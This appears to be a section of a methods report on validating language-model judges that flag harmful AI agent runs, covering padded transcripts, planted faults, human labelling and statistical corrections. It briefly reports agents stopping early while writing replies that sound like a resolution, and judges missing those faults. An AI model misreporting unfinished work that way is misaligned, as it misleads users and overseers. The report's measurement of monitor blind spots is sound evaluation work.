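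Good padding consists of varied, relevant steps, such as reading files that the agent could reasonably have opened. Repeating old steps is easier, but it can make a clean run look faulty. KC repeats steps to make a run worse and test whether a judge prefers it for being longer. In Mohammadi's test with a real agent, the step-checking judge flagged four runs that the rules had passed, and in all four the agent had repeated a call.

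Even a carefully padded transcript is probably easier to judge than a real long run. The agent did not react to the added steps, so they contain no dead ends that led it to change its plan. In a real run, the harm may also depend on something the agent read a hundred steps earlier. If the judge does worse on padded transcripts, that is therefore good evidence that length hurts it, but an unchanged score is weaker evidence that length has no effect.

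In the re-rendering test, the researcher writes one run in both arms' formats, for instance once as direct tool calls and once as a script. The events are identical, so both versions should get the same verdict. Ghafouri made milder changes to 60 clean runs, reordering the fields of a call or adding a zero after a decimal, and found little effect. Bigger changes can matter more. An, Jang and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentVidBench*, a test of agents that answer questions about videos, that an older scoring method penalised valid runs because their logs gave frame numbers instead of times.

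Some verdicts will change by chance. Ghafouri's judges agreed with themselves on 93.4% of second readings, so a 7% flip rate between the two formats may not be an effect of the format. The researcher should also have the judge reread some unchanged transcripts to measure how often verdicts flip by chance, as Zhou and colleagues did in their wrapper experiment. The direction of the flips matters too, because random flips partly cancel out, while flips in one direction shift the judged rate.

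Suppose discrimination is 0.85 in the baseline arm and 0.65 in the changed arm. If padding lowers the baseline figure to 0.70 and re-rendering lowers it only to 0.83, length is the main problem, and a judge with a longer context window is worth trying. If neither lowers the figure, the cause may be the agent's wording, or the combination of length and format. Padding and re-rendering the same run would test the combination.

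### Removing evidence instead of adding a fault

To test a judge that scores success, a researcher can remove something the agent did right. Each question in AgentVidBench (September 2026) comes with a list of findings needed to answer it, and the judge scores how well the agent obtained and used them. An and colleagues took real runs and deleted everything that supported one finding, including the tool calls, their results and every later mention. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.41. In 73% of cases, the judge lowered its rating for the removed finding.

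They also wrote runs that confidently gave the right answer without any tool calls or observations. The judge scored these 0.096 on average, compared with 0.758 for real runs on the same questions, so its scores did not depend on confident prose alone. Researchers could use the same deletion to compare two arms. If it lowered the score by 0.40 in the baseline arm but only 0.20 in the changed arm, the judge's scores would depend less on the evidence in the changed arm.

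### How many clean runs the test needs

Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. A judge with that rate would have a 2.5% chance of raising no false alarms in 100 clean runs. If 50 of 1,000 runs were faulty, it would flag about 43 of them and about 34 of the 950 clean runs, so only about 55% of its flags would be correct.

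The same uncertainty affects a comparison between arms. Even if the judge raises no false alarms on 100 clean runs from each arm, its true false-alarm rate could be zero in one and 3.6% in the other. At a harm rate of 20%, this would create a false change of 2.9 points. With 500 clean runs per arm and no false alarms, the false change could be about 0.6 points. When harm is rare, it usually makes sense to spend more of the budget on clean runs than on planted faults. Planting ten faults in the same parent does not reduce this uncertainty, because it adds no clean runs.

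### Why an agent's own faults may be harder to catch

Mohammadi also let Qwen2.5-14B run the support desk for 60 requests. The rules found faults in 13 runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these, although it had flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same experiment. The gap is too large to be due to chance, even with so few runs.

In the planted early stops, the agent ended by telling the customer that it was looking into the request and would get back to them. In the seven real early stops that the judge missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded like a resolution. The program that planted the faults never produced this kind of stop. Mohammadi and Ghafouri also planted only one fault at a time, while real agents can make several connected mistakes in one run.

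A planted-fault test can show that a judge treats the arms differently, but equal results do not prove that it will treat real harm equally, because the intervention may have changed which faults the agent makes. To test for this, the researcher can take real harmful steps from each arm and plant them in clean runs from both. If the judge misses the changed arm's faults in both arms' transcripts, the problem is the kind of fault. If it misses the same fault only in the changed arm's transcripts, the problem is how those transcripts look.

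## Labelling runs from both arms and correcting the difference

Planted faults may differ from the ones the agents make themselves, so the researcher also has people label a sample of real runs from both arms and compares their labels with the judge's verdicts. The researcher can then use the same labels to correct the judge's estimate of the difference between the arms, or to replace it.

### Drawing the sample

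The simplest sound design is to draw tasks at random and label both arms' runs on each one. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives this rule for any experiment in which every condition handles the same items. Pairing can also give a narrower confidence interval from the same number of labels. Suppose 20% of runs in each arm are harmful and the researcher labels both runs on 200 tasks. If harm in one arm is unrelated to harm in the other, the 95% interval for the labelled difference is ±7.8 points. If the two runs get different labels on only 10% of tasks, the interval is ±4.4 points.

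Labels on 200 of an arm's 1,000 runs are weak evidence about the whole arm unless those 200 were drawn at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds for samples that weren't. If nobody knows how the 200 runs were picked and 40 of them are harmful, the arm's harm rate could be anywhere from 4% to 84%.

Labelling mostly the runs that the judge flagged can make its sensitivity look higher than it is and hide much of the difference between arms. In the changed arm of the running example, the judge flags 135 of the 1,000 runs, 95 of them harmful, and passes 865, 105 of them harmful. A researcher who labels all 135 flagged runs and a random 100 of the others will find about 12 harmful runs among those 100. The judge then seems to have caught 95 of 107 harmful runs, a sensitivity of 89% instead of 47.5%. In the baseline arm, the same procedure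 gives 99% instead of 90%, so the gap between arms looks like 10 points instead of 42.5.

Statisticians call this verification bias, and weighting the labels removes it. Each of the 100 labels stands for 8.65 runs, so the 12 harmful runs stand for about 105, and the estimated sensitivity returns to 47.5%.

Weighted samples work best when most labels go to the largest group. With 200 labels in the changed arm, labelling 100 flagged and 100 unflagged runs gives a standard error of 2.7 points on the harm rate of the arm's 1,000 runs. Labelling 27 flagged and 173 unflagged runs, in proportion to the group sizes, gives 2.2 points, and plain random sampling gives 2.5. Choi and colleagues found a larger gap between equal and proportional labelling when they grouped a model's answers by its stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 points for equal labelling and 2.46 for proportional.

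If harm is rare, even a well-drawn sample may contain too few harmful runs. At a harm rate of 1%, a random sample of 200 runs includes about two. The researcher can label every run that the judge, the action-level check or the final-state check flagged, plus a weighted random sample of the rest. But if 200 labelled runs from the rest contain no harm, the upper 95% limit on the harm rate among the rest is still 1.5%.

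The labelled runs must also be new to the judge's designer. Arawjo warns that even glancing at disagreements and adjusting the judge's prompt makes the judge fit those runs too well, so the labels understate its errors.

### What the labellers see

If labellers read the same shortened transcript as the judge, they can miss the same payroll file and reach the same wrong verdict. They need the full log, including the calls made inside scripts, and the list of changes to the environment. People also overlook things in a 200,000-token run, perhaps more often than in a short one. Attaching the results of the action-level and final-state checks to every log in both arms helps labellers decide where to look. Planting a few faults in logs from both arms will show whether labellers miss more in one arm.

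Labellers shouldn't know which arm a run came from, what the researcher expects or what the judge decided. The common rendering described earlier hides some format differences, but an agent that writes scripts will still look different from one that doesn't. The researcher can ask labellers to guess the arm after each run and publish how often they were right. It also helps if the same person labels both runs of a task, at different times, so that a strict labeller is strict with both arms.

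*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares the raw output of a decompiler, which reconstructs source code from a compiled program, with the same output after a language model has refined it. A judge and a person who didn't know the hypotheses agreed about which arm was better, each preferring the refined code in at least 18 of 20 pairs. They disagreed about the size of the difference, which was 2.8 times larger in the judge's scores than in the person's. Nearly all of the disagreement was about one arm, the raw output. One labeller and 20 pairs are too few to tell whether the judge or the person was wrong.

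### Six prompts and one scorer

Crayton's audit is the most detailed of this kind, though it studied replies to chat prompts, not agent runs. Six models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, under six prompt conditions. Replies counted as positive if they made an unsupported claim about the invented subject. An automatic scorer applied fixed rules and sent ambiguous replies to DeepSeek V4 Pro. The reference labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3, with MiniMax M3 as a second rater. No person labelled the replies, so "error" here means disagreement with Mistral.

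The scorer matched the reference on 92.4% of a balanced sample of 288 replies, and its pooled F1 was 0.916. The table splits the same replies by prompt, with 48 for each.

| Prompt condition | Unsupported claims flagged | False alarms | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 27 of 27 | 7 of 21 (33.3%) | +14.6 points |
| Soft cue | 7 of 10 | 1 of 38 (2.6%) | −4.2 points |
| Neutral | 23 of 23 | 1 of 25 (4.0%) | +2.1 points |
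| Existence | 15 of 16 | 3 of 32 (9.4%) | +4.2 points |
| Confidence | 20 of 20 | 5 of 28 (17.9%) | +10.4 points |
| Authority | 28 of 28 | 1 of 20 (5.0%) | +2.1 points |

Each false-alarm rate is based on 20 to 38 replies, and a test of whether the rates are all equal gives p = 0.105, so the spread could be due to chance. The table shows that a high pooled F1 is compatible with large differences between conditions, but it doesn't establish that this scorer has such differences.

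Crayton also drew a sample of 550 replies that deliberately included many difficult ones. On this sample, the scorer's F1 was 0.669, and 63% of its flags under the Authority prompt were correct, compared with 97% in the balanced sample. According to the reference labels, unsupported claims were 25 points more common under Authority than under Existence in the ordinary replies, but 5 points less common in the difficult ones. Although these figures have no confidence intervals, they show why a sample of hard cases helps researchers find failures but can't be used to estimate how often they occur, since its error rates depend on how many hard cases the researcher included.

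In the strongest part of the study, both raters labelled the same replies to four follow-up prompts for 300 pairs of a model and a question. The Neutral prompt asks the model to reconsider. Certainty-only expresses confidence in the model's knowledge. Confidence adds that the subject exists and asks for an unhedged answer. Existence×Directness tells the model to assume that the subject exists and answer directly.

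| Contrast | Automatic scorer | Reference rater (95% interval) | Second rater | Error of the scorer's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-only minus Neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to +7.8) | +2.3 | +7.0 (1.3 to 12.8) |
| Confidence minus Neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (2.1 to 11.8) | +10.7 | +4.3 (0.3 to 8.5) |
| Confidence minus Existence×Directness | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 | +0.3 (−3.3 to 4.0) |

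So one scorer exaggerated one difference fourfold and measured another almost exactly.

The reference labels are uncertain too. The two raters disagreed on 4.75% of the 1,200 replies, and changing seven of the 600 labels used to calculate the +2.3 would reduce it to zero. Reducing the contrast between Confidence and Existence×Directness to zero would take 50 changes.

### Crayton's protocol

Crayton turns this experience into seven steps to repeat for every difference a study reports. This report adds the examples from agent experiments.

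1. Before seeing any effect, write down the definition of a positive label, both prompts, the cases and their weights, the versions of everything involved, and the largest judge error in the difference that would be tolerable.
2. Draw a random or explicitly balanced sample from both arms, on the same cases. Keep any collection of hard cases separate.
3. Hide the hypotheses, expected directions and automatic labels from the raters. Have two of them label part of the sample independently, and report how often they disagree.
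4. Publish the four error counts for each arm, and for each route through the scorer. In an agent experiment, a judge that reads short runs whole but searches long ones has two routes, and the intervention may change how many runs take each.
5. On the same cases, estimate the difference from the automatic scores, the difference from the reference labels, and the gap between those two, with an interval.
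6. Check that both arms measure the same thing, that the audit observed errors in each arm, that it applies to the cases in the study, and that the same-case comparison passed. Then keep the result, weaken it to a claim about direction, reject it, or set it aside.
7. Repeat the validation after any change to the prompts, scorer, models, sampling or raters.

The first check in step 6 can fail even if every label is right. Crayton's Existence prompt allows the model to answer hypothetically, so a model that invents a detail may simply be following the prompt. Crayton therefore set aside the comparison between Authority and Existence, although the reference labels showed a difference of 15 points on 100 pairs. A new system prompt that authorises the office assistant to share payroll files would cause the same problem, because an identical email would break the rules in only one arm.

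The protocol requires a lot of labelling. The same-case audit took 2,400 ratings, and Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-alarm rates of around 20% to 30% requires 292 negative replies per arm.

### Correcting each arm's rate

The formula for the judged harm rate can also run backwards. If the researcher knows the judge's error rates, the true rate follows from the judged one:

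> corrected harm rate = (judged harm rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The table applies it to the running example, where the false-alarm rate is 5% in both arms, and sensitivity is 0.90 in the baseline arm and 0.475 in the changed arm.

| Error rates used | Baseline arm | Changed arm | Difference |
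|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 13.5% | −8.5 points |
| Each arm's own | 20.0% | 20.0% | none |
| Sensitivity pooled over both arms (0.6875) | 26.7% | 13.3% | −13.3 points |

Correcting each arm with its own error rates recovers the true difference. Correcting both with a pooled sensitivity is worse than not correcting at all, because it divides the false gap of 8.5 points by 0.6375, which widens it to about 13.3 points. A researcher who validates the judge on a mix of transcripts from both arms and then corrects the comparison this way would end up further from the truth, and would probably be more confident in the result.

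### What the correction costs in labels

In practice the error rates are estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an interval that includes their uncertainty, built on this approximation:

> variance of the corrected rate ≈ [*j*(1 − *j*)/*n* + *p*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*h* + (1 − *p*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*c*] ÷ (*s* − *f*)²

Here *j* is the judged rate from *n* runs, *p* the true harm rate, *s* the sensitivity estimated from *h* harmful runs, and *f* the false-alarm rate estimated from *c* harmless ones.

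Finding 40 harmful runs in the changed arm takes about 200 random labels. With only 40 harmful runs, the sensitivity estimate has a standard error of 7.9 points, which contributes 3.7 points to the standard error of the corrected harm rate. The false-alarm rate, estimated from the other 160 labels, contributes 3.2 points, and the judged rate, estimated from 1,000 runs, contributes 2.5. Combined, these give the corrected rate a standard error of 5.5 points. With the baseline arm's uncertainty included, the corrected difference is zero with a 95% interval of ±11.9 points. Judging unlimited extra runs would narrow the interval only to ±10.4 points.

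Crayton's correction was even less precise. With 48 labelled replies per prompt, it reduced the difference between Confidence and Neutral from +11.3 points to +3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Direct labels on the 300 pairs had given an interval from +2.1 to +11.8 for the same difference.

The same problem occurs in the running example. Comparing the 200 labels from each arm directly, without the judge, would give an interval of ±7.8 points, narrower than the ±11.9 after correction. The Rogan-Gladen formula uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, so it leaves out the most direct evidence, that 40 of the 200 labelled runs were harmful.

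Choi and colleagues tested how often this correction saves labels. They had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which made 56 pairs of judge and judged model. The correction needed fewer labels than direct labelling in only 6 pairs on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to whether the correction would save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts took four times as many labels as direct labelling.

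Their formula implies that, in the running example, using the judge would roughly halve the number of labels needed in the baseline arm. In the changed arm, the correction would need 2.6 times as many labels as direct labelling. Both figures are optimistic because they assume unlimited free verdicts from the judge and a supply of runs already known to be harmful or harmless.

The correction does have an advantage when the share of harmful runs differs between the labelled runs and the arm as a whole. In simulations in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, it was the only one of five methods that stayed unbiased then. This depends on the judge's error rates being the same in the labelled runs as in the rest. An experimenter who reuses labels from an earlier agent has to assume that the intervention did not change those error rates, though it may have.

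### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a small labelled sample with the judge's verdicts on all the runs. Its plain form measures the judge's average error on the labelled runs and subtracts it from the judged rate. In the changed arm, the judge would typically flag 27 of the 200 labelled runs (13.5%), while the labellers call 40 harmful (20%). The judge's rate is 6.5 points too low, so the corrected rate is 13.5% plus 6.5 points, or 20%.

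The judge's flags help when the sample is unrepresentative by chance. Suppose the labellers find 44 harmful runs in the sample of 200, and the judge flags 29 of the same 200. From the labels alone, the estimated harm rate is 22%. But the judge flagged 14.5% of the sample and only 13.5% of the whole arm, which suggests that harmful runs are overrepresented in the sample. The plain method subtracts that one-point difference, which lowers the estimate to 21%.

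A refinement called PPI++ chooses how far to trust that hint:

> corrected rate = labelled rate + weight × (judged rate in the whole arm − judged rate in the labelled sample)

The best weight is about 0.79 for the baseline arm and 0.58 for the changed arm. With these weights, the unlucky sample gives 21.4%. If the judge is useless, the best weight is zero and the estimate uses only the labels. The Rogan-Gladen formula does much worse with such a judge because it divides by a number close to zero.

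Arawjo gives a formula for how many labels the judge is worth:

> effective labels = labels ÷ [1 − *r*² × (1 − labels ÷ runs)]

where *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels. In the baseline arm *r*² is 0.67, so 200 labels do the work of 434. In the changed arm it is 0.25, and they do the work of 249. Arawjo suggests aiming for at least 0.4 and giving up on the judge below 0.2. The intervention has moved this judge from clearly useful to barely worth having.

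The next table compares the methods on the running example, with 1,000 judged runs and 200 random labels per arm. The true difference is zero, and the figures treat the arms as independent.

| Method | Expected difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts alone | −8.5 points | ±3.3 |
| Rogan-Gladen, pooled error rates | −13.3 points | ±5.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen, each arm's own error rates | none | ±11.9 |
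| Labels alone | none | ±7.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference in each arm | none | ±6.2 |

The two narrowest intervals belong to the two wrong answers.

Prediction-powered inference relies on random labelling within each arm. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications to AI evaluation also assume that the sampling plan was fixed in advance. A researcher who uses early labels to choose which runs to label next needs one of the newer versions designed for adaptive sampling.

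Small samples also cause problems. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition, but at a harm rate of 20%, 30 labels would cover only about six harmful runs, too few to compare harm between conditions. If the judge happens to agree with every label, the method treats the judge as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements per condition, one in each direction, and disclosing them.

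Correction can still be necessary when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81, which researchers usually call almost perfect, could produce false positives in about 37% of tests designed to limit them to 5%.

### The four methods on a real comparison

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (May 2026) tested these methods where the truth was known. It compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Each figure is Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with a 95% interval.

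| Method | Maths (truth: +0.3) | Biology (truth: +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts alone | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates, twice the labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

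In biology, the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Correcting with error rates shared by both models turned a small advantage for Gemma into an apparent deficit of 33 points. PPI++ correctly favoured Gemma but overestimated the difference, and its interval excluded the true difference.

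The maths result is more worrying for anyone who plans to share labels between arms if a test finds no unequal errors. The gap between the judge's figures for the two models was 0.12, with an interval that included zero, yet sharing labels still led to a confident finding of a difference where almost none existed. Failing to find unequal errors in a small sample is therefore a weak reason to pool the arms, and labelling each arm separately is the safer default.

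### Deciding what to report

Before seeing any score, the researcher should fix a tolerance, meaning the largest judge error in the difference that wouldn't change the conclusion. The labelled runs then give an estimate of that error, as in step 5 of Crayton's protocol. The decision follows from the first row that applies:

| Situation | What to report |
|---|---|
| Harm means something different in the two arms, one arm has no random labelled sample, or the labellers' disagreements could account for the whole difference | Withhold the difference and explain why |
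| The whole interval for the judge's error in the difference lies within the tolerance | The difference as measured, with the tolerance |
| The judge's error may exceed the tolerance, but prediction-powered inference gives a narrower interval than the labels alone | The corrected difference |
| The correction doesn't narrow the interval, or every run in the comparison has a label | Only the labelled difference |

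In the running example, the judge's error, estimated from the labels, would be −8.5 points, with an interval from −14.7 to −2.3. That is outside any reasonable tolerance, so the researcher reports the corrected difference, which is zero plus or minus 6.2 points. The researcher should state in the paper that the intervention might still have changed the harm rate by several points in either direction. Crayton's comparison of Certainty-only with Neutral belongs in the last row because all 300 pairs have labels, and the comparison of Authority with Existence belongs in the top row.

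Justifying the uncorrected difference takes many labels. Even if the judge is as accurate in both arms as it is in the example's baseline arm, showing that its error in the difference is within 3 points would take at least 500 labels per arm, unless pairing reduces the noise. With fewer labels, a researcher may be able to defend only the direction of the effect. Researchers can also use the labels to set the upper limit on unequal error that Schultzberg's bounds require, which is better than assuming one.

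The researcher should also choose the correction method in advance, perhaps using a small pilot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns against picking whichever estimator gives the most favourable answer, and recommends weakening the claim when the judge's error rates look bad.

### What to publish for each arm

The table shows the figures a reader needs, filled in with the typical results of the running example.

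| Figure | Baseline arm | Changed arm |
|---|---|---|
| Runs judged, runs left unjudged | 1,000, 0 | 1,000, 0 |
| Judged harm rate | 22.0% | 13.5% |
| Runs labelled at random | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful runs flagged, missed | 36, 4 | 19, 21 |
| Harmless runs flagged, passed | 8, 152 | 8, 152 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 90% (77% to 96%) | 47.5% (33% to 63%) |
| False-alarm rate (95% interval) | 5% (3% to 10%) | 5% (3% to 10%) |
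| Harm rate from labels alone | 20% ± 5.5 | 20% ± 5.5 |
| Corrected harm rate | 20% ± 3.8 | 20% ± 5.0 |

Each arm also needs:

- the transcript statistics described earlier, including length, parsed calls and reasons for stopping
- the harm rates from the action-level and final-state checks
- the judge's exact version, prompt and view, and the share of runs that took each route through it
- how the researcher drew the labelled runs, with any weights
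- how often the labellers disagreed, and how often they guessed the arm correctly

The paper should report the judged, labelled and corrected differences between the arms side by side, with the estimated error of the judged difference and intervals that account for the pairing of tasks. Releasing the labelled runs with the judge's verdicts would let readers recompute all of these values using a different definition of harm or a different correction.
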